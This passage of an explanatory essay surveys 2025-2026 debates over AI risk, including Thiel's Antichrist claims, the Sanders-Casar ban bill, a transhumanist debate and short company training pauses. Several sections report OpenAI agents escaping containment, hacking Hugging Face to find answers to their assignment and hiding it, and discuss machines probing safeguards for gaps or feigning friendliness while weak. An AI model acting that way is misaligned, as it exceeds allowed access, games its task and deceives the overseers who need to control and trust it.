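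Religious critics objected to Thiel's use of scripture. Yuin Labs' *Termites* quotes the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, who said that in Thiel's view any attempt to regulate AI or slow technology becomes "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist". Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, rejects the essay's opening claim that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist. The katechon is a biblical force that holds the Antichrist back. Thiel told his San Francisco audience that the United States was the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist, which makes it hard to say what his theory would rule out.

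Seen & Unseen replies to Thiel that "we have been here before". It cites the thanksgiving services of January 1814, when the war against Napoleon was nearly over. Many Christians of the time took Napoleon for the Antichrist. More and Andreessen both argued that a long record of failed prophecies should make people doubt the next one. If that record counts against predictions of extinction by AI, it counts at least as much against a prediction that the Antichrist will arrive this century.

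Arc traces Thiel's conception of the Antichrist to Carl Schmitt, a German legal philosopher who joined the Nazi party and feared "the satanic unification of the world". Thiel discovered Schmitt through the scholar Wolfgang Palaver, who is very critical of Schmitt. Schmitt is a clearer reactionary influence on the dispute over AI than any found in Bostrom's papers, but his politics are not evidence that a world state would be safe.

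*The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026), by Cesarale and Pasquinelli, two secular critics on the left, suggests that the timing suited investors' anxieties about an AI bubble. This is speculative, and Lichtenberg's objection is stronger. He accepts that Thiel may be sincere but argues that Thiel's language closes the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith if its supporters are said to be serving the Antichrist.

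### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, asked in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* why Thiel calls "those who want regulations over AI" legionnaires of the Antichrist, and whether technology billionaires think they have a divine right to rule. Thiel's original remark was only about three people and world government, though his later lectures came close to justifying Sanders's broader description.

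On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The immediate reason was an accident in July, when more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents also tried to hide what they were doing.

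Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise the bill's main provisions. It would:

- permanently ban superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new Cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process
- shut down companies that break the law and imprison people for up to 20 years
- make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere

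The sponsors argue that companies admit they are losing control of their products and have not kept their promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, cites earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if it became too dangerous. Casar added that AI is less regulated than "the average food truck".

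*Sanders Moves to Ban the AI the Pentagon Buys* (Shalev, 2026) quotes an interview in which Sanders said, "I understand that people will call me a Luddite", and added that he would rather be called an alarmist than someone who "fell asleep at the switch". He has more in common with the Luddites of 1811 than Bostrom does, because he also objects to lost jobs, the power of billionaires and the electricity that data centres use. But he says that AI could benefit humanity under proper controls. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) also names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the bill's supporters, whereas the original Luddites never had the support of people who made the machines.

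*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports a Senate speech in early December in which Sanders said that he would "rather be safe than sorry". He compared AI to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which any state would shut down. The comparison is not enough to justify a permanent ban on something nobody has built, because inspectors close a restaurant after someone falls ill and let it reopen once the kitchen is clean. The case for such a ban also needs Bostrom's 2002 argument about the limits of trial and error.

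### Would the ban cover AI that already exists?

The strongest objection to the bill concerns its definitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill also forbids any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said that the models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By their account, the bill would therefore outlaw systems that people already use.

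The sponsors could reply that they mean to restrict existing AI because they consider it dangerous, but the pause they want is supposed to be temporary. If current models fall under the precursor rule, the permanent part of the bill would still restrict them after the pause ended. The rule also applies to anyone who possesses or funds such a system, and the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so a researcher who had downloaded a capable model might risk prison.

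The bill's definition of superintelligence is also broad. According to the sponsors' summary, it includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower standard than the usual one, which requires a system to far surpass people. The bill needs a higher threshold, or a list of dangerous abilities that inspectors can test for.

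Some people who worry about AI oppose the bill for other reasons. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the world may need a pause of several years and wants an AI agency, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements, but American companies would have to stop before anyone else had signed. The campaign group ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence but rejects another measure that Sanders supports, a moratorium on data centres. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls a purely domestic moratorium "unilateral disarmament", the same phrase More used for partial relinquishment in 2000.

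Thiel's argument applies only partly to the bill. A new American department is not a world government. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compares the proposed agreements to those of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons by treaty for decades without merging into one state. The risk of stagnation is more relevant, because the ban on superintelligence has no end date. Requiring Congress to renew the ban every few years would answer much of that objection, and would follow More's own rule that regulators should set a time to review their decisions.

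In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. It would still need a good definition of the term, which the Sanders-Casar bill uses once and never defines. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A law would have to specify how much of this use to allow.

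### Trump from "hoax" to "guardrails"

The fight over the bill does not follow party lines. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump, have both opposed data centres. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, but three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

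Trump's language changed more than his policy. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Casar thinks some Republicans might support his skinny bill, but it would need Trump's consent unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto.

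## 2025 and 2026: What transhumanists now say, and what the researchers ask for

Thiel accused Yudkowsky of wanting to stop science. Transhumanists who have known Yudkowsky since the 1990s mostly complain instead that he treats a possible disaster as certain. They disagree with each other about how dangerous AI is, how soon it will surpass people and who should control it.

### The Humanity+ debate

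On 9 January 2026, Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online at an event run by Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association. In *AI and Human Change* (2025), Vita-More had invited people to hear four old friends talk without a script, and complained that the argument about AI had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration". Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary of the recording, and Mindplex published a report by a writer who places himself "firmly and unapologetically in the hardline pro-AI camp". The two accounts nevertheless agree on the main positions.

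More applied two of his arguments against Bill Joy to AGI: delay means more deaths from ageing, and only a global authoritarian regime could enforce a ban. He found Yudkowsky's scenarios convincing only as stories with an ending chosen in advance, though he did not claim that the risk was zero. He asked why many AIs with different training and starting points would all turn against people, and why none of them would compromise or settle for a good enough result.

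Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as an AI with a single goal would. He said that Bill Gates wants many different things but is not going to give you a billion dollars. Yet people can live safely alongside someone as powerful as Gates even if he is indifferent to them, because he has to obey the law and cannot overpower everyone else. More and Yudkowsky disagree about whether people would have any such protection from a superintelligence.

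Yudkowsky's main objection was to "black box" AI, systems whose makers cannot inspect or understand their reasoning. He expected any superintelligence built this way to end in disaster, whether or not it was a language model. Some researchers hope to solve the problem by learning to read the models' internal workings. He compared this to playing a clever game against an alien whose mind you can read, but who is smarter than you and getting smarter.

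The Mindplex writer replied that people are black boxes too, since even close friends sometimes do unexpected things. That is true, but people limit the damage by not giving any one person unlimited power. Yudkowsky also thought that many people start out friendly, whereas an AI that says the right things while it is weak might not stay friendly after it becomes much smarter.

Sandberg took a middle position. He thought messy systems with unclear, changeable goals resembled human brains. He believed nobody could prove such systems safe, but enough layers of protection might make them safe enough. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but a stack of slices may have no hole that goes all the way through.

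A calculation shows the model's appeal and its weakness. If each of five safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten, and they fail independently, only 1 in 100,000 dangerous actions gets past all of them. But over 100,000 dangerous actions, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent. The safeguards may not fail independently either, because an intelligent machine can look for gaps in them. If 1 percent of its attempts get past every safeguard, the failure rate is about a thousand times higher.

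Sandberg conceded that the "Swiss cheese" of layered defences would eventually fail, but thought this acceptable if people survive and can repair the holes. He distinguished threats that need control from above, such as nuclear weapons, from threats such as computer viruses, which antivirus companies and well-meaning hackers keep in check. He thought AI might fall in between.

Vita-More wanted people to consider what AIs prefer rather than just restrain them. She called this "bilateral alignment" and argued that every relationship needs some slack, because people stop trading with anyone who takes all the money on the table. "We're all good people," she told the others. "We're not aligned." She also argues on her website that metaphors such as the paperclip machine assume rigid goals, leave out human oversight and present speculation as prediction.

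Her criticism of the metaphors is fair if someone offers them as proof, since a story about paperclips only illustrates how a disaster might happen. Her advice about slack makes most sense for AIs that are roughly as powerful as people. The four friends can tolerate their disagreements partly because none of them could overpower the rest of humanity. A much stronger machine would have less need to trade, which was also the weakness in Hal Finney's reply to Joy.

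When Vita-More asked what would happen if someone broke a ban, Yudkowsky described the United States and China bombing data centres in North Korea with conventional weapons. Sandberg did not dismiss this as fantasy, saying that treaties, including dull documents that few outsiders want to read, strongly affect how states behave. But he expected AI to become harder to monitor as it needed less computing power, whereas making nuclear weapons takes huge enrichment plants.

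Sandberg and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on whole brain emulation, copying a human brain into software. Sandberg has long favoured it as another route to superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" copies who would modify one of themselves, check the result and proceed carefully. Eugen Leitl had wanted people to use emulation to catch up with the machines before anyone built a superhuman AI, but in 2001 Yudkowsky argued against waiting for it. Yudkowsky now has more hope for enhanced human minds than for any machine built from scratch.

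Yudkowsky thought the four of them had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That seems true of them, but not of everyone in the movement. A commenter on Ben Goertzel's 2025 essay about Yudkowsky called giving birth to artificial "mind children" a cosmic destiny and duty. Someone with that belief might accept a risk that Yudkowsky would refuse, even if the two agreed on the odds.

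### Goertzel and Miller on who should control AI

In October 2025, Goertzel replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He recalled that Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind in New York in 2000 and tried to persuade the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build an AGI. Goertzel considers this a contradiction that has lasted for decades. It was less of a contradiction at the time, because Yudkowsky then believed a careful project could succeed where a careless one would fail.

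Goertzel agrees that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but he calls the leap from that uncertainty to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". In his view, Yudkowsky treats intelligence as pure mathematical optimisation and ignores how experience, a body and other minds shape it. Goertzel thinks a machine able to understand the universe deeply is unlikely to pursue its goals in a narrow and pig-headed way. He points out that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and that developers can already use training to influence how language models behave.

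The evidence about animals is weak. Mammals care for their young because evolution favoured those that did, and nobody will breed an AI under the same conditions. People have wider compassion than other mammals, yet they still keep billions of animals in factory farms. The evidence about training is better because it concerns AI systems themselves, but it shows only that developers can influence their models, not that they can control them. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide it, although the company trains its models not to do such things.

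Goertzel also accused the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader corrected him in the comments, noting that Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of disaster is about a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel doesn't think language models alone will lead to AGI, and he is building a different kind of system, Hyperon, which he wants to be capable of reflection and moral judgement. His disagreement with the book is therefore partly about whether his own design would be safe, a question in which he has an obvious interest.

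He fears AGI less than what frightened people might do. He argues that a ban could drive the work underground, or that regulations could hand control to a small elite. He would rather have thousands or millions of people build and govern open-source AGI together, because it would then be less likely to serve the narrow aims of one company or army. He also worries about the years before superintelligence, when automation might destroy jobs in countries that cannot afford a basic income, leading to terrorism and "fascist crackdowns".

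Wide participation would reduce the danger that one group uses AGI to rule everyone else. It would do less to keep AGI from escaping everyone's control, and might make that more likely, because any one of millions of participants could remove the safeguards from a copy.

Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, shares Goertzel's fear of concentrated power. He debated Yudkowsky for four hours, and according to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* they have similar long-term goals. Miller argues that a pause would raise the chance of a "singleton", a single AI that dominates the world, which he considers the greatest danger. This could happen if law-abiding competitors stopped and one secret or military project carried on without rivals. It would be less likely if inspectors could find such a project, so the argument depends largely on how well a treaty works.

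Other veterans of the old mailing lists took Goertzel's side. Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, wrote that he had disagreed with Goertzel about some things in the late 1990s but now agreed with nearly all of his reply to the book. He especially liked the line about a failure of imagination.

### More's doubts about a sudden singularity

More thinks Yudkowsky and many transhumanists exaggerate how quickly AI will change the world. In 2025 More published two essays on the subject, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. He expects a surge of progress rather than a sudden break, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology and because laws, habits and distrust slow its spread.

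A reader of the second essay supplied figures that support him. American productivity rose by 110 percent over the 35 years to 1985, but by only 79 percent over the next 35. Annual growth therefore fell from about 2.1 to 1.7 percent, whereas an approaching singularity ought to raise it. In what appears to be his reply, More agreed that there was no trend towards faster growth, but noted that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend. The figures stop in 2020, so they cannot show whether one has begun.

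Giulio Prisco writes in *A conversation with Max More* that he used to find the extropians' forecasts unrealistically optimistic, but that the progress of AI has made him far more hopeful. His old friend More has become more cautious, and doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. More recommends preserving people's bodies or brains after death, in the hope that later doctors can revive them, since a cure for ageing may come too late for his generation.

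In the January debate, More added that language models were running out of good training data and had not done anything truly novel. The second claim is out of date. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

More's doubts also weaken his case against a pause. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the delayed AI would have cured ageing, the expected loss from a year's delay is about 3.6 million lives instead of 36 million, and cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.05 percentage points would outweigh it. But if current AI is not about to become superintelligent, a pause would also remove less danger. His doubts make the question less urgent but don't show which side is right.

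### Wood's third option

David Wood wants to cure ageing without superintelligence, partly because he thinks despair about ageing makes people willing to gamble on AI. Someone who expects to die anyway may accept a dangerous machine as the only hope of a cure. Wood predicts that visible progress against ageing would make such people more patient. He admits that profit, rivalry between countries and personal prestige also drive the rush to build superintelligence.

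His foundation's experiments use ordinary mice aged 18 months, which would normally live to about 30 months. The aim is to at least double their remaining life, which he compares to treating 50-year-olds so that they live to 110 on average instead of 80. A first project combined four treatments between 2023 and 2025. Wood says the benefits added up but fell short of the target. A second project, now in a pilot phase, will combine eight treatments and probably give each one more than once.

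Wood hopes to reach the target in mice by the end of 2030. In one scenario, treatments available around the world would make people over 60 at least five years younger biologically by 2035, and ten years younger by 2040. Among adults, the risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so a ten-year improvement would cut a treated person's annual risk by more than half. If everyone who needed the treatment received it, waiting for a safer superintelligence would lead to fewer than half as many deaths.

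The dates are guesses, as Wood says. There is also little evidence that the people who build AI would slow down because of good results in mice. Those motivated by money or power would have no reason to. But the plan would be worthwhile even without this effect, since a treatment for ageing would save lives whatever happened with AI. Wood presents the plan as an addition to safety research, regulation and selective pauses, and thinks a campaign that offers people something to build will do better than one that only asks them to give things up.

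### What the campaigners want to stop

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of hostility to technology in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They list technologies they publicly champion, including nuclear energy, cryonics, the enhancement of human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. They would let people who understand the dangers risk their own lives on a "mad invention". They even approve of London's coal-fired industrialisation, despite the lung cancer it caused, because it raised living standards.

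Few people who disliked technology would choose that list, since several of the items are unpopular. The two men want to treat superintelligence differently because it would endanger everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also campaigns for an international halt.

PauseAI, a campaign group with members in many countries, wants to stop development of the largest general-purpose models until people know how to make them safe. It says almost all existing AI would remain legal. Its members use AI to translate and improve the group's website, and in its statement of values the group rejects "purity spirals" about being against AI.

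The table compares these demands with what the transhumanist critics want.

| Who | What they want to stop or limit | What they support or would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence, larger training runs, research that makes AI cheaper to build, and unmonitored ownership of more than eight of the best chips of 2024 | Nuclear energy, cryonics, human enhancement, challenge trials |
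| PauseAI | The largest general-purpose models, until they can be made safe | Almost all existing AI and most future AI |
| Wood | Reckless development, through regulation and selective pauses | Treatments for ageing, developed with existing AI |
| More | Links between powerful AI and dangerous systems | AI development under ordinary liability law |
| Goertzel | Control of AGI by a few companies or states | Open-source AGI that many people govern |

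Every row would require someone to stop doing something. Yudkowsky and Soares's is by far the most restrictive, and their limit on chips would affect much more than superintelligence. Scientists use the same chips to model the climate and search for drugs, and a laboratory with nine of them would need international monitoring. As rwallace warned in 2011, it is hard to stop AI without also restricting computers. Yudkowsky also told the Humanity+ audience that governments need to bring dangerous biotechnology under control. He joked that the intelligence needed to destroy the world falls by one IQ point every eighteen months.

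The length of the ban matters too. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, notes in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that Yudkowsky would wait until enhanced people were wise enough to build a superintelligence without a fatal mistake. Landau-Taylor allows a very optimistic 25 years to invent the enhancement and another 25 for the enhanced children to grow up. At today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die of ageing in that time. For someone who cares only about people now alive, and who expects superintelligence to end ageing, the ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than about 22 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is nearly certain, so he can accept those deaths. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, even a ban that removed it entirely would not be worth those deaths, unless people cured ageing in some other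 way.

Some supporters of a pause don't see it as a loss. *Pausing AI is progress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause would be full of research and learning, and that accelerationists are wrong to lump all technologies together. The second point is a good answer to anyone who treats opposition to one technology as opposition to all of them. The first is less convincing, because a pause would still postpone any good the forbidden models might have done.

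Others who worry about AI are eager for its benefits. Rudolf and Florence, who take the risk of extinction seriously, published a long essay on what could go well, from household robots to the end of involuntary death. They want medicine to cure every disease "as fast as possible". They agree with the accelerationists that growth and innovation matter enormously, but object that e/acc supporters treat the usefulness of innovation as a law of nature and show no curiosity about exceptions.

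### Members who dislike technology

PauseAI reports that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists and that many have worked on AI, though this is its own description rather than a count. There seems to be no published survey of whether people who fear extinction by AI are more hostile to a range of other technologies than people who don't. It would be easy to ask both groups about nuclear power, genetically modified crops, vaccines and treatments for ageing. If the worried group were consistently more hostile, the first charge would have some support.

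The campaign against AI includes people with other motives. PauseAI's American branch welcomes anyone who wants a pause, including artists who object to the use of their work, actors who want to protect their likenesses, and climate activists. Some supporters are comfortable with an anti-technology tone. PauseAI lists the possibility that a mass movement will "drift, polarise, or turn anti-AI" among the strongest objections to its work.

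The people who proudly call themselves Luddites mostly have different concerns from existential-risk researchers. Slashdot's *Luddite tech skeptics see bad outcomes for labor and humanity* quotes the artist Molly Crabapple, who defines a Luddite as someone who rejects the parts of technology that are "meant to disempower, deskill or impoverish" people. The article contrasts Yudkowsky's interest in the largest imaginable threats with the neo-Luddites' interest in jobs. According to Landau-Taylor, some of the people who fear extinction themselves denounce other opponents of AI as Luddites.

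### Did the warnings speed AI up?

ITIF complained in 2015 that the warnings would slow AI down. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accused the people giving the warnings of doing their best to speed AI up. Landau-Taylor made the fullest case for this second charge in January 2025, arguing that anyone who tells ambitious people that superintelligence is possible and immensely powerful should expect some of them to build it.

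His evidence covers three companies:

- **DeepMind.** Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the Singularity Institute and met the company's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the cause, was also an early investor.
- **OpenAI.** Yudkowsky's arguments inspired its founders, two of whom, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, had signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference some months earlier. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder close to effective altruism, gave it $30 million and received a seat on the board.
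- **Anthropic.** Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 and cited concerns about safety. It soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's largest donors.

Landau-Taylor adds that effective altruists invited AI laboratories to recruit at their conferences from 2015. He also says that in 2013 he raised the danger with the head of Yudkowsky's institute, who accepted that it was plausible but gave no argument that the benefits would be greater. Rudolf and Florence report that Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting him interested in AI.

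The links to DeepMind and Anthropic are the strongest part of this argument, because they involve early money and a stated motive. They are much better evidence than ITIF offered for its claim about investors, but they don't show how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. Google and Facebook were already investing heavily, and Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. If DeepMind and OpenAI had never existed, other companies would probably have built similar systems later, perhaps by one year or perhaps by ten.

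The two sides also judge the earlier arrival of AI differently. If the warnings brought a cure for ageing three years closer, then by Andreessen's reasoning they will save about 110 million lives, even though his manifesto lists "existential risk" among the bad ideas he opposes. For Yudkowsky, the same three years are a disaster because researchers lost time they needed to make AI safe. Some critics say the warnings held AI back, and others say they hurried it along. They cannot both be right about the overall effect, though each could be right about a different period.

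Landau-Taylor expects the mistake to happen again. He argues that if campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, it will take over the research for the military rather than stop it. He also sees no reason to expect a delay to lead to better decisions, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse. This overlooks the main reason most supporters give for a delay, which is that researchers could use the time to work out how to control AI. Technical knowledge usually accumulates even when governments decline. But his objection applies to anyone who, like Yudkowsky, has little hope that such research will succeed in time.

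### The pauses and restrictions of 2026

For several years the warnings had little visible effect on the companies. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introduces an interview with Soares by mentioning the open letter, the draft laws and the famous scientists of 2023, then adds, "And then: we moved on." People began to use AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

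In 2026 two leading companies did hold something back. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Anthropic's executives were frightened by the ability of their own model, Mythos, to defeat cybersecurity. In April the company limited a preview of Mythos to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. About two months later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5".

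OpenAI went further and in August announced a two-week pause of part of its training, Axios reported. The company's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) describes a second pause, of all training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The two pauses add up to less than four weeks, while the signatories of the 2023 letter had asked every laboratory for a six-month pause.

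The immediate causes of the pause were a model's abilities and a failure of containment, not an open letter. The long history of warnings may still have mattered. If a company's founders had never heard of an AI escaping control, the company might not have been looking for one, or might have treated the incident as an ordinary software fault. The ideas that helped to start these companies may therefore also have given them a reason to stop for a few weeks.

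PauseAI says experts have made the arguments and drafted the policies, but there is still no general pause or strong control on the most advanced AI because politicians need pressure from an organised public. It uses the same argument to ask for more funding. OpenAI, meanwhile, has resumed training its most capable models, now without live internet access.
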